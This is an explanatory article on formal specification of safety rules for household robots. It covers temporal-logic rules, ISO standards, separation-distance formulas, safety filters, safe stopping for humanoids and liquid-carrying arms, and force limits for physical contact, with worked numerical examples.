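# Formal specification of safety constraints for household robots

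## World models, safety rules and the standards they start from

Formal specification means writing what a system may and may not do in a mathematical language, precisely enough that a program can check the system against the specification. Engineers routinely do this for drones, automated controllers and medical-device software. It is harder for household robots because people in a home move as they please, and nobody has listed the things in it that matter.

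Take a robot that carries a glass of water from the sink to the kitchen table. A small child plays on the floor along the way, and a vase stands near the edge of a low shelf. The owner wants two rules:

1. Do not hit the child.
2. Do not break anything.

Any babysitter would understand rules against hitting and breaking things, but a computer cannot check them until someone defines hitting and breaking in quantities that a robot can measure or calculate. Hitting is fairly easy to define in terms of distance, speed and force. Breaking is hard to define because whether an object is broken depends on its material, its function and what its owner wants from it.

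Companies already sell robots for errands of this kind, though the robots do not yet manage much alone. The American firm 1X opened pre-orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month according to a lawyer's article on Mondaq, which also lists the Chinese maker Unitree's R1 at $4,900. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report published by SMARTmania, describes NEO as a 30-kilogram robot with a soft body that does only basic chores by itself. For other chores, a 1X employee in a VR headset steers it remotely, by appointment. In an early press trial, with a human steering throughout, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Buyers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. Figure, a Californian competitor, began testing its robots in homes in late 2025. *Physical AI takes robots into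 factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, in Figure's September results, its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. These figures do not measure whether the robots completed the tasks without causing harm.

### The three parts of a guarantee

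*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem of proving an AI system safe into three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of the home, the robot and the people in it, and of how their states can change. It gives the possible outcomes of a command to the motors. The model need not be complete. Checking the first kitchen rule requires the positions and speeds of the child and of every moving part of the robot, but not the colour of the vase. The second rule also requires the vase's weight, the position of the shelf's edge and perhaps how the water sloshes when the robot brakes.

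The child is hard to model, because nobody can write an accurate and readable equation for a toddler. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a nondeterministic model, which allows a set of possible behaviours, such as any movement up to some top speed, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to check the rule against every behaviour in the set. This makes the robot more cautious, since it must allow for a sprint that the child will almost never make.

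The safety specification is a formal statement, in the terms of the world model, of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Unlike a reward function, the numerical score that much of AI training maximises, it must be possible to satisfy completely. Once a robot has kept clear of the child, staying even farther away does not satisfy the specification any better, so the specification creates no pressure to push some quantity to an extreme.

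The verifier is a procedure that proves the robot meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Testing alone gives much weaker assurance, because a thousand safe trips past calm adults are little evidence of how the robot will behave around a two-year-old. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that a million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence about its failure rate only as long as other drivers behave as they did during the test.

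A safety proof holds only relative to the world model, so the chance of a modelling error limits what it guarantees about the real robot. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, and a proof covers n steps. Then the real robot obeys the rule with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that updates its model ten times a second, with an error chance of one in a million per step, this lower bound is about 96.5% after an hour (36,000 steps) and about 42% after a day. The proof guarantees only this bound, though the robot may do far better because not every modelling error leads to a collision.

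The same paper includes a household robot among its worked examples, but the example is far from a formal specification. It is written in English, with no formulas. The specification lists cleaning rooms, organising and fetching items, and moving safely around people, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The paper acknowledges that "harm" is vague, with edge cases over which people disagree. The specification doesn't mention property, so it doesn't protect the vase. The world model consists of the variety of home layouts and tasks, plus "constraints governing the behaviour of the robots", which by the paper's own definitions belong in the specification. The example names no verifier. The paper's self-driving car example is more developed. Its specification is a ranked set of rules, each in whatever formalism suits it, with a smaller core that a backup system maintains when the car leaves the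 conditions it was designed for.

Engineers often replace "harm" with something easier to measure. A substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a capable planner works around the rule. For example, a robot with a cap on the force it may apply to the vase can still push the vase gently off the shelf.

### Three ways to write a rule

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked, from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Three of the levels describe nearly everything roboticists now attempt in homes.

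At level 3, people write formulas by hand for limited properties that are easy to express in formal language, such as "The gripper stays at least half a metre from the child." SMARTmania reports that 1X promises to let NEO's owner mark rooms that the robot must not enter, which is in effect also a level 3 rule. A room has coordinates, so simple arithmetic can determine whether the robot is inside it.

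Level 4 rules are written in logic, and trained networks determine whether the human concepts in them apply to the physical scene. The rule might be "the vase is never broken", with a network classifying from camera images whether the vase is broken now. An engineer can read the rule and reason about it, but the network is opaque, and any proof holds only as far as the network's outputs are correct.

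At level 2 the rule stays in ordinary language and a black-box model interprets it. Many current robots can take rules in this form because they run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a trained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. An owner who asks such a robot to bring the water "and mind the vase" has given it a level 2 specification. This covers far more than any formula could, since the network has learned something about vases and how to be careful around them. But nobody can predict how the network will interpret the words, and a verifier has no formal statement to check.

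A robot's architecture affects which levels are achievable. In a modular robot, one component interprets the sensors, another stores a description of the scene, a planner proposes actions and a controller carries them out. A formula can refer to the stored description. A VLA may map images almost directly to movements and may contain no readable value for "the vase is near the edge". Applying a formal rule to it then requires building a description of the scene separately.

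### The kitchen rules as formulas

Formulas about a scene use predicates, which are true-or-false statements about its current state. For example, Holding(robot, glass) is true while the robot has the glass in its hand, and On(glass, table) is true while the glass is on the table. Grounding means deciding from sensor or simulator data whether a predicate is currently true.

Predicates describe a moment, and rules need to describe a whole errand. Temporal logic supplies operators for that. Treat the errand as a sequence of states, one per time step, and let p and q be statements about a state:

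- *always p* holds if p is true now and at every later step.
- *eventually p* holds if p is true now or at some later step.
- *p until q* holds if q is true now or becomes true at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

The two kitchen rules then have a first draft. Words in bold have no definition yet.

1. always not **Hits**(robot, child)
2. for every **object** x in the kitchen: always not **Broken**(x)

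Both are incomplete. If a child running into a stopped robot counts as a hit, then no robot in a small kitchen can guarantee the first rule when the child may move in any direction, and a verifier will rightly reject every design. The definition of Hits must therefore specify who was moving and how fast.

The second formula is false if the vase already had a crack this morning or if the child knocks it down. The owner meant that the *robot* should not break things, which involves causation. Dalrymple and colleagues point to several formal theories of causation and harm, but grant that neither notion is easy to formalise. Another gap is that "for every object" in practice covers only the objects the robot has noticed.

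A robot that never leaves its charger would satisfy both rules. The errand therefore needs its own formula, eventually On(glass, table), and someone has to decide whether the errand or the safety rules take priority when the child sits down in front of the table and stays there. The ranking of rules in the self-driving example is meant to resolve such conflicts. A further rule, Holding(robot, glass) until On(glass, table), forbids letting go of the glass on the way. As defined above, this rule also fails if the glass never reaches the table, so a robot that waits all afternoon for the child to move would violate it. Logicians use a weaker "until" that doesn't require the glass to reach the table.

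Grounding is harder to get right than the operators, and it can fail in ways that careful logic cannot repair. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm keeps well away from the pitcher and passes every clearance check, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. The rule against breaking things was correct, but the robot's description of the scene lacked the relation between the cord and the handle.

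Tsai and colleagues' main example is close to the kitchen one: a robot carries a hot drink past a person or a dog and must not spill it on either. They distinguish the requirement people intend, the version engineers encode, the evidence the robot has at that moment, the command the check permits, and what physically happens. Each step can go wrong while the others are right. For example, the encoded rule may omit the dog, or the observation behind an approval may be several seconds old. If a new request arrives halfway, the robot is still holding a hot drink, so abandoning the task safely means putting the cup down first. These are thought experiments, not measurements, but a proof about the encoded rule covers only part of the chain from intended requirement to physical outcome.

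### What the standards ask

Manufacturers start from an existing international standard, ISO 13482. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2014 as *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. It covers "mobile servant robots", which move around and handle objects for people, and excludes toys, medical robots and any robot faster than 20 km/h.

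Parts of it are surprisingly close to logic. It defines a "safety-related object" as a human, domestic animal or piece of property to be protected from harm, and a "protective stop space" as the region in which the robot will stop if such an object enters. For the child, that is nearly a formula:

always ( Inside(child, stop space) implies eventually Stopped(robot) )

"Eventually" is too weak here, since a robot that stopped an hour later would comply. A usable version needs a deadline and a size for the stop space, and that size depends on the robot and its application. Under ISO, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and intended use, and manufacturers design their methods of estimating risk case by case. Which property deserves protection also depends on intended use, so the vase counts if the manufacturer's description of the robot's purpose covers it. According to the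 text, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions existed when it appeared. "Verification" also has a looser meaning there than in the research literature. It means confirming with objective evidence, which need not be a proof, that the robot meets its requirements.

ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020 and now lists it as due for revision. The draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and no longer covers robots that carry people. The 2014 edition included domestic animals or property "where appropriate", but the draft is limited "primarily to human safety", so the vase would have less protection than before unless the final wording differs. By June 2026 ISO had moved the final draft into its approval phase.

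The revision will not supply the missing definitions. *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), an interview with the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee, describes an update that covers hazards, risk assessment and scenarios of use but sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms suited to people and robots working together. Lee considers this a serious gap as humanoids move toward homes. The criticism is fair on collaboration, though the 2024 draft does include an example method for evaluating braking distance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is developing.

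Factory standards are more precise but do not apply to household robots. The new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, expressly excludes service robots and consumer products (ISO, 2025).

The stop-space formula hides a problem with two-legged robots. A robot on a wide wheeled base can cut its power and stand still, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The German maker Neura says that its 80-kilogram model first tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. "Stopped" therefore needs a definition as much as "broken" does. An ISO panel on robots that lose stability expects to publish a standard by mid-2028. ISO's listed project on the subject, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial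 mobile robots*, is still a committee draft. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers to ISO 13482 for household robots.

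## Keeping a safe distance from people

A person can walk into a parked robot, and a robot that backs away may end up against a wall. A rule against hitting people therefore has to depend on what the robot is doing at the moment of contact. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) defines several such rules for wheeled robots and proves that a broad class of controllers obeys them.

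Counters and shelves don't move, so the robot is responsible for any collision with them and a simple rule is enough. *Static safety* requires the robot's distance from every stationary obstacle to stay above zero.

For people the paper uses *passive safety*, which requires the robot to be at rest at any contact:

always ( Moving(robot) implies distance(robot, person) > 0 )

A stopped robot does not violate this rule if a child runs into it, and the impact comes only from the child's own speed. The rule still permits some bad behaviour, such as stopping in a doorway just as someone hurries through with a laundry basket. It also permits a robot to stand still with a kitchen knife pointing into the aisle, because the formula includes positions and speeds but not what the robot holds.

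*Passive friendly safety* requires the robot to stop far enough from a person that the person can notice it and stop too. The specification must therefore also assume how long people need to react and how hard they can brake. Mitsch and colleagues take the definition from a study of vehicles in city traffic, where both values are easier to estimate than they are for a young child.

### The separation distance, term by term

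Passive safety yields a minimum distance at which the robot must start to brake. In the worst case the robot and the person head straight for each other. The robot drives at speed v, takes up to ε seconds to react, and then brakes at a rate b. The person moves at up to V. The distance between them has to cover:

- the person's walk, V(ε + v/b), because the robot needs ε seconds to react and v/b seconds to brake, and the person can keep walking throughout;
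- the robot's travel before the brakes act, vε;
- the robot's travel while it brakes, v²/(2b), because its speed falls steadily from v to zero and so averages v/2 over v/b seconds.

Take a person who walks briskly at 1.6 m/s and a robot that drives at 0.8 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 1 m/s². The robot needs 0.9 s to come to rest. The person covers 1.44 m in that time, and the robot covers 0.08 m before braking and 0.32 m during it:

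1.44 + 0.08 + 0.32 = 1.84 m

This also adds the size and deadline missing from the "protective stop space" in ISO 13482. Whenever a person comes within 1.84 m, the robot must be at rest within 0.9 s.

The person's walking accounts for more than three quarters of the distance, so the most effective way to reduce that distance is to shorten the time the robot needs to stop. The table shows this, with each row changing one thing in the example.

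| Change | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.84 m |
| The robot reacts in 0.05 s | 1.72 m |
| The robot brakes at 2 m/s² | 1.04 m |
| The robot drives at 0.4 m/s | 0.92 m |
| The robot is speeding up at 1 m/s² when the person appears | 2.09 m |
| A slippery floor halves the braking | 3.44 m |
| Passive friendly safety, for a person who reacts in 0.7 s and brakes at 2 m/s² | 3.60 m |

The row on speeding up uses the full condition from Mitsch and colleagues, in which the robot may accelerate at a rate A until it reacts:

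distance > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

With A = 0, the required distance reduces to the sum above. Passive friendly safety adds Vτ + V²/(2bₒ) to this distance, where τ is the person's reaction time and bₒ is the person's braking deceleration.

Sensor error increases the required distance. If the robot knows its position only to within 5 cm, the distance grows by 5 cm. An error in speed has a larger effect because speed appears in several terms. A robot that measures its speed as 0.8 m/s but may be driving at 0.9 m/s needs about 2.1 m. The formula also treats the robot and the person as points. In a real kitchen, the distance must be measured between their outermost parts, and V must cover a hand grabbing for a falling spoon as well as walking legs.

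### What this means in a narrow kitchen

Few kitchens have 1.84 m of clear floor around everyone in them. The formula can also be solved for the highest speed allowed at a given gap. With the same person, reaction time and brakes, the robot may drive at up to 0.66 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away, 0.44 m/s at 1 m, and 0.19 m/s at 0.5 m. Below 16 cm it may not move towards the person at all, because the person can cover that distance before the robot reacts.

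Suppose the robot has to pass someone at the sink in an aisle 1.2 m wide, and the person and the robot each take up half a metre. That leaves a 20 cm gap, which limits the robot to about 2 cm/s. At that speed it needs about 50 seconds to travel one metre, which an owner would probably not tolerate.

The paper's calculations also show that a robot must slow down in tight spaces, especially among moving obstacles. Its standard robot accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts in 0.05 s. With 1.25 m to the nearest obstacle, as in a corridor, the robot may drive at 1.48 m/s if obstacles are stationary, but only at 0.77 m/s if they can move at up to 1 m/s. With 0.25 m, as in a doorway, these limits fall to 0.61 m/s and 0.12 m/s. For a robot that accelerates faster but reacts more slowly, among obstacles that move at up to 2 m/s, the doorway limit is zero.

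The basic condition is cautious partly because it requires the full distance in every direction, even towards things the robot is driving away from. Mitsch and colleagues also prove the safety of a refined version, which measures the distance from the person to the robot's intended path. For a person beside the path, this distance only has to cover how far the person could walk, so the required distance falls from 1.84 m to 1.44 m. A counter doesn't move, so V is zero and the robot may drive right alongside it.

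Each remaining option has a drawback. An engineer can assume a lower human speed V because cooks mostly stand still, but then the guarantee fails if a child sprints in. The robot can wait until the kitchen is empty, or its makers can accept that slow contact will happen and limit the force instead of the distance.

### What the machine-checked proofs establish

Mitsch and colleagues model the robot as a hybrid system, which combines a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. They write their formulas in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for such systems. A formula of the form F → [program] G means that if F holds at the start, G holds after every possible run of the program. With ⟨program⟩ instead of [program], the formula means only that at least one run ends with G true.

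The program for passive safety is a loop. In each round the person picks any direction and any speed up to V. The robot then has three options:

1. It may always brake.
2. If it is at rest, it may stay there.
3. It may speed up along a new curve, but only if the distance condition holds for every obstacle.

Both then move for at most ε seconds according to the equations of motion, and the loop may repeat any number of times.

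The program does not specify which permitted option the robot takes, so one proof covers every controller that chooses only from those options. The proof also leaves V, b, A and ε as symbols, so the result holds for all their values. The theorem is that if the robot starts at rest, passive safety holds after every possible run.

The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step of the loop can make false. Here it is that whenever the robot moves, the person is farther away than

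v²/(2b) + Vv/b

Braking preserves the invariant. While the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at a rate of at most v + V, and the required distance shrinks at a rate of exactly v + V because v falls by b every second. The gap therefore never falls below the required distance, which reaches zero when v does. The extra terms in the condition for speeding up ensure that the invariant still holds at the robot's next decision.

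KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, checked every step of the proof. It found 85% of the steps automatically, but the researchers supplied the invariants, the hardest part, by hand. They compared distances along two perpendicular axes to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a person standing diagonally to those axes may have to be up to 1.4 times as far away as the distance given by the formula.

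The model assumes that the robot drives forward in curves, that its brakes always provide a deceleration of at least b, that it detects the obstacles that matter, and that no obstacle moves faster than V. A household robot may not meet these assumptions. The theorem on passive friendly safety uses the ⟨ ⟩ form, so it proves only that the person *could* stop in time, not that the person will.

A robot that never leaves its charger could be safe, so the paper also proves that a safe robot can reach a target zone and stop inside it, provided no obstacle blocks its straight path and the zone is long enough for its approach speed. At 0.2 m/s, with the brakes and reaction time above, about 4 cm is enough. The robot can also cross the path of a moving obstacle, but only if the obstacle never drops below some minimum speed. A child who sits down in the doorway breaks that assumption, and no theorem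 could then guarantee that the robot gets through.

To connect the proofs to a physical robot, Mitsch and colleagues use a monitor, a program that reports when a running system violates a formal rule. KeYmaera X, a newer version of the prover, derives the monitor from the same model. At every control step, the monitor checks whether the model allows the change between the previous readings and the latest ones. If a person has moved faster than V, or the controller has sped up when the distance condition forbade it, the robot falls back to a safe action such as stopping. This can limit the damage, but the proof no longer guarantees safety because one of its assumptions has already failed.

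### Reachable sets for a robot arm

Passive safety requires the robot to be at rest before any contact. This holds if the region the robot can cover before it stops does not overlap the region the person can cover in the same time. For a robot on wheels, both regions are roughly discs on the floor.

A robot arm needs the same test in three dimensions, because its elbow may swing towards a person while its hand moves away. Engineers enclose each part of the arm in a simple shape and compute the space that the shapes sweep out. For the person, they use a *human reachable set*, which contains every point that any part of the person's body could occupy by a given moment. The simplest version is a ball around each tracked joint. If a person's hand can move at 2 m/s and the robot arm needs 0.3 s to react and stop, the ball around the hand has a radius of 0.6 m, plus any measurement error. A tighter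 version uses anatomy, since a hand cannot be farther from its shoulder than the length of the person's arm.

A controller built on these sets repeats a short cycle:

1. It plans a small movement, say the next 50 milliseconds, followed by a full stop.
2. It computes the space the arm would sweep until it is at rest, and the space the person could reach by then.
3. If the two do not overlap, the arm carries out the movement and keeps the planned stop in reserve.
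4. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the stop it kept from the previous round.

An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a stop that has passed the check. Roboticists including Matthias Althoff and Jakob Thumm have built arm controllers on this principle. Like any nondeterministic model of a person, the reachable set makes the robot cautious. Someone chopping vegetables within reach of the arm may never touch it, but their reachable set overlaps its path nearly all the time.

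### Safety filters

The arm controller is a *safety filter*, a component between the robot's policy and its motors that changes or blocks any command that would break a constraint. The filter checks every command regardless of how the policy produced it, so the policy can be a trained network that nobody fully understands. Tsai and colleagues list three main ways to build a safety filter: backup plans like the arm's stored stop, control barrier functions, and reachability analysis.

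A *control barrier function* is a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. So h may fall, but only in proportion to how much of it is left, and it can never cross zero.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.1 m from a person who is standing still. With d for the distance between them, h = d − 0.1. If the robot approaches at speed u, then d falls at the rate u, and the condition becomes

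u ≤ α(d − 0.1)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s from 0.6 m away and 0.2 m/s from 0.3 m away, and may not approach at all at 0.1 m. If the policy outputs 0.4 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 0.6 m and cuts it to 0.2 m/s at 0.3 m. A robot that always drives at the limit gets from 0.6 m to 0.28 m in one second and to 0.17 m in the next, then keeps approaching 0.1 m without crossing it. Several joints and several people produce many such inequalities, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted command closest to the policy's output.

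*Reachability analysis* works backwards from a failure to find every state from which some sequence of commands still avoids it. For a robot that drives towards a counter and brakes at 1 m/s², those are the states in which the distance d exceeds v²/2, where v is the speed. At 0.8 m/s the robot needs 0.32 m to stop, plus 0.08 m for its reaction time. A filter of this kind need not override the policy until the last safe moment, whereas the barrier function above starts slowing the robot much earlier. The drawback is that the calculation grows rapidly with the number of quantities involved. The counter problem involves only distance and speed, so a table with ten values for each has 100 entries. Unitree's G1 humanoid has 29 joints, each with a position and a speed, and the same table would have 10⁵⁸ entries. For such machines engineers train neural networks to approximate the answer, but the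 approximation lacks the exact calculation's proof of safety.

### Where the filters break

A safety filter covers only the people the robot has detected, so it won't block motion toward a toddler under the table if the camera misses the child. An outdated detection is nearly as bad, because a person can move 0.8 m in half a second.

Mitsch and colleagues prove a theorem for robots with limited vision, which they call *passive orientation safety*. The robot is responsible only for obstacles inside its field of view, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path. An obstacle that comes from outside that area is at fault if it hits the robot. They consider this suitable for structured spaces such as roads with lanes. In a home, this rule puts a baby at fault for crawling into the robot from behind. A more cautious designer could treat every blind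 corner as if someone stood just behind it. The walking-person formula would then limit the robot to 0.44 m/s when it is one metre from an open fridge door that hides half the room.

A safety filter can fail even with perfect sensing if its model of the robot's dynamics is wrong. The condition u ≤ α(d − 0.1), where u is the robot's speed toward the person and d is the distance between them in metres, assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. If an engineer finds the robot sluggish and raises α to 4 per second, the filter permits 1 m/s at 0.35 m from the person. To stay within the limit as it approaches, the robot would have to slow at 4 m/s². Its brakes manage only 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop and hits the person, even though the filter permitted its speed. The engineer can prevent this by building the braking limit into h, which requires knowing that limit for the particular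 floor and load.

Sometimes no command satisfies the constraints. In the barrier example the person stood still. If the person may walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes

u ≤ α(d − 0.1) − 1.6

and at 0.6 m, with α = 1, the robot would have to reverse at 1.1 m/s. With a counter behind it, it cannot. This is the parked robot again: a filter that tries to guarantee distance from a moving person promises something that the person can take away. Passive safety avoids the trap, because it asks the robot only to be at rest in time and braking is always available. Programmers often avoid the deadlock by turning hard limits into heavy penalties, so that the optimiser always returns something. The command it returns may then break the rule that the filter was supposed to enforce.

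### When stopping causes the harm

So far, the robot has always had a safe fallback, which is to stop when no task action satisfies the constraints. Stopping safely is harder for a robot that carries soup or stands on two legs, because it could spill the soup or fall over.

*Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) measures how a hard stop affects liquid in an open container. A fixed seven-joint Franka arm carried a cylinder of water 80 mm across through a curved motion, and the researchers triggered an emergency stop when the arm was near its highest speed, about half a metre per second. A controller that braked quickly and smoothly, but had no model of the water, stopped the arm in 0.73 s, tilting the surface by 22.3 degrees and spilling the water. The researchers' own controller stopped the arm in 0.87 s and tilted the surface by 5.3 degrees, just over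 the 5-degree limit.

The controller models the water as a pendulum hanging from the moving container. For this cylinder the pendulum is 21 mm long, based on the container's width and the water's depth. Twenty times a second, the controller computes the fastest stop over the next two seconds that keeps the tilt within the limit, so a plan is always ready when someone presses the button. The tilt limit is one of the heavy penalties described above, not a hard constraint, and the arm exceeded it by 0.3 degrees.

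The gentler stop takes 0.14 s longer. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.22 m in that time, so a robot carrying a full glass has to start braking earlier than one carrying an empty glass. In a thought experiment, Tsai and colleagues compare two deliveries that differ only in whether the container is full. A stop that works with the empty container throws the contents of the full one at the person, and a gentler stop avoids both the collision and the spill only if it begins sooner. Their robot would prioritize avoiding the person over limiting the spill.

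Hynninen and Kyrki also deliberately gave the controller a wrong model. With the pendulum set 50% too long, the water tilted by 8.1 degrees, 62% over the limit, although the simulator had predicted only 5.5. With the pendulum 50% too short, the arm braked more gently than it needed to, and the tilt stayed at 1.8 degrees. A household robot would often have the wrong length, because the formula fits cylinders and boxes but not many real mugs. The method also assumes that the arm may move in any direction while it stops and that all directions are equally hazardous, which is false when the person stands on one side. The test used a single motion of a fixed arm, and a robot that also rolls or walks has more ways to disturb the water.

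Humanoids have a more basic problem, since they have to keep balancing to stand still. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the power cut with a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. A state counts as stoppable if the fallback has a high enough probability of reaching that stance without a fall, a collision or an overstretched joint.

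Nobody can compute exactly which states allow the robot to stop safely, so the researchers trained a network to identify them. They recorded 40 runs in which a Unitree G1 picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it across the room and put it down. They then replayed the recorded states in a simulator and launched the fallback stop from each one to label it safe or unsafe. Further sampling concentrated on the kinds of states that the network misclassified. The network can block a stop that would fail, and it can also trigger a stop before the robot enters a state from which it could no longer stop.

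On five runs that the network had not seen, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but also flagged 30% of the safe ones, so a home robot using it would keep freezing for no reason. The unsafe states occurred mostly during picking and placing. In most unsafe cases the robot's feet did not move, but its upper body hit something as it took up the supposedly safe stance. The fallback had learned to balance without any information about its surroundings. This problem would presumably be worse in a narrow kitchen, with cupboards at head height and a child at knee height.

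The network's ability to detect unsafe states also depends on floor friction. In simulation, it detected 88.8% of them under normal conditions and 74.7% when the researchers raised the friction, because feet that grip too well make the robot tip over their edges. Sun and colleagues argue that a cautious setting, which detected over 99% of unsafe states in simulation, satisfies safety integrity level 2, an industrial grade for the reliability of safety functions. This claim is too strong, because accuracy on simulated states from one task does not establish the reliability of a complete safety function on a physical machine. In recorded runs of the physical robot, the detection rate was 94.1%.

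In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) train a controller to bring the G1 humanoid to a stop from almost any movement. They also train two networks, one to predict the probability that the stop will succeed and the other to estimate how close the body is to an unrecoverable height or tilt. When a stop command arrives, the robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings, a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches its joints to a damped mode and falls in a controlled way.

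In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that began from recorded human movements, most of them unlike those it was trained on. It performed well at speeds below 2 m/s and worse between 2 and 3 m/s. Deciding when to give up and let the robot fall is harder. In a separate test of 16,161 trials, the check that makes this decision wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that were bound to fail and rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. The robot would therefore fall needlessly almost twice for every failed stop the check prevented. A factory may accept this to protect the robot, but in a home the robot could fall on someone.

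Long and colleagues also tried five motions on the physical robot, 30 times each, and triggered the stop near each motion's riskiest moment. The hardest motion ended in failure 28 times out of 30, in line with the networks' prediction. But the team did not log the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the networks' own output, so the result is weak evidence that the networks are accurate.

Their method does not consider taking one more step before stopping, which a person would do without thinking. A robot in mid-stride may be able to stop only after that step. The separation distance would have to allow for the extra step as well. If the step takes half a second, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s comes 0.8 m closer.

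## Limiting force when the robot touches a person

A distance rule is not enough for a robot that people want to touch. A home robot puts a cup into someone's hand, steadies an older person who is getting out of a chair, and collides with people in narrow aisles. It also needs a rule for how hard a touch may be. That rule can supply a definition missing from the first kitchen rule, always not Hits(robot, child). Hits is true when the robot breaks this condition for some region r of the person's body:

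always ( Touches(robot, person, r) implies force ≤ F(r) and pressure ≤ p(r) )

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, already gives values of F and p for factory robot arms that share a workspace with workers. In its *power and force limiting* mode, a moving robot may touch a person if force and pressure stay below the maximum for the body region it touches. ISO carried these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current factory standard (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026).

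### Force limits by body region

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits for twelve body regions. Seven of these limits appear below, each with the doubled limit calculated for brief impacts.

| Body region | Sustained force (N) | Brief impact (N) | Stiffness k (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
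|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |

A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of a 14 kg load. Effective mass is the mass of the part of the body involved in a collision. It is 0.6 kg for a hand, because the hand can swing away, and the whole body's mass for a standing person's thigh.

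ISO distinguishes *transient* contact, which lasts less than half a second and lets the body part recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot traps the body part against something else and keeps pressing. Tissue tolerates short loads better, so the transient limits are twice the quasi-static limits, except for the skull, forehead and face.

This distinction is hard to encode because it is ambiguous. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) points out that the specification sometimes classifies a contact by whether the body part is free to move and sometimes by how long the force lasts. Suppose a robot pinches a hand against a counter and lets go after 0.2 s. The contact is transient if classified by duration, with a limit of 280 N, but quasi-static if classified by freedom of movement, with a limit of 140 N.

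The pressure limit protects against force concentrated on a small area. A force of 140 N that may be harmless from a padded palm can break the skin when it comes from the corner of a tray. Zanella and colleagues note that where pressure is the tighter limit, doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The specification has to limit the robot's speed before contact. Controllers that stop the robot on contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak of force much, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024).

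ISO derives that limit from a simple collision model. The robot is a mass m_R, the body region is a mass m_H, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. The two masses approach each other at speed v.

1. The spring is most compressed, and the force greatest, when both masses move at the same velocity. Momentum is conserved, so that velocity is m_R v/(m_R + m_H).
2. By then the masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) is the *reduced mass*.
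3. The spring holds this energy. A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/(2k).
4. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/(2k), with F at its limit, gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO's derivation assumes that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any rebound starts.

Take a Franka Panda, a common research arm, that bumps into a person's chest. ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries, which gives 5.545 kg for this arm without a load. Then

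μ = 5.545 × 40 / 45.545 = 4.87 kg

v = 280 / √(4.87 × 25,000) = 0.80 m/s

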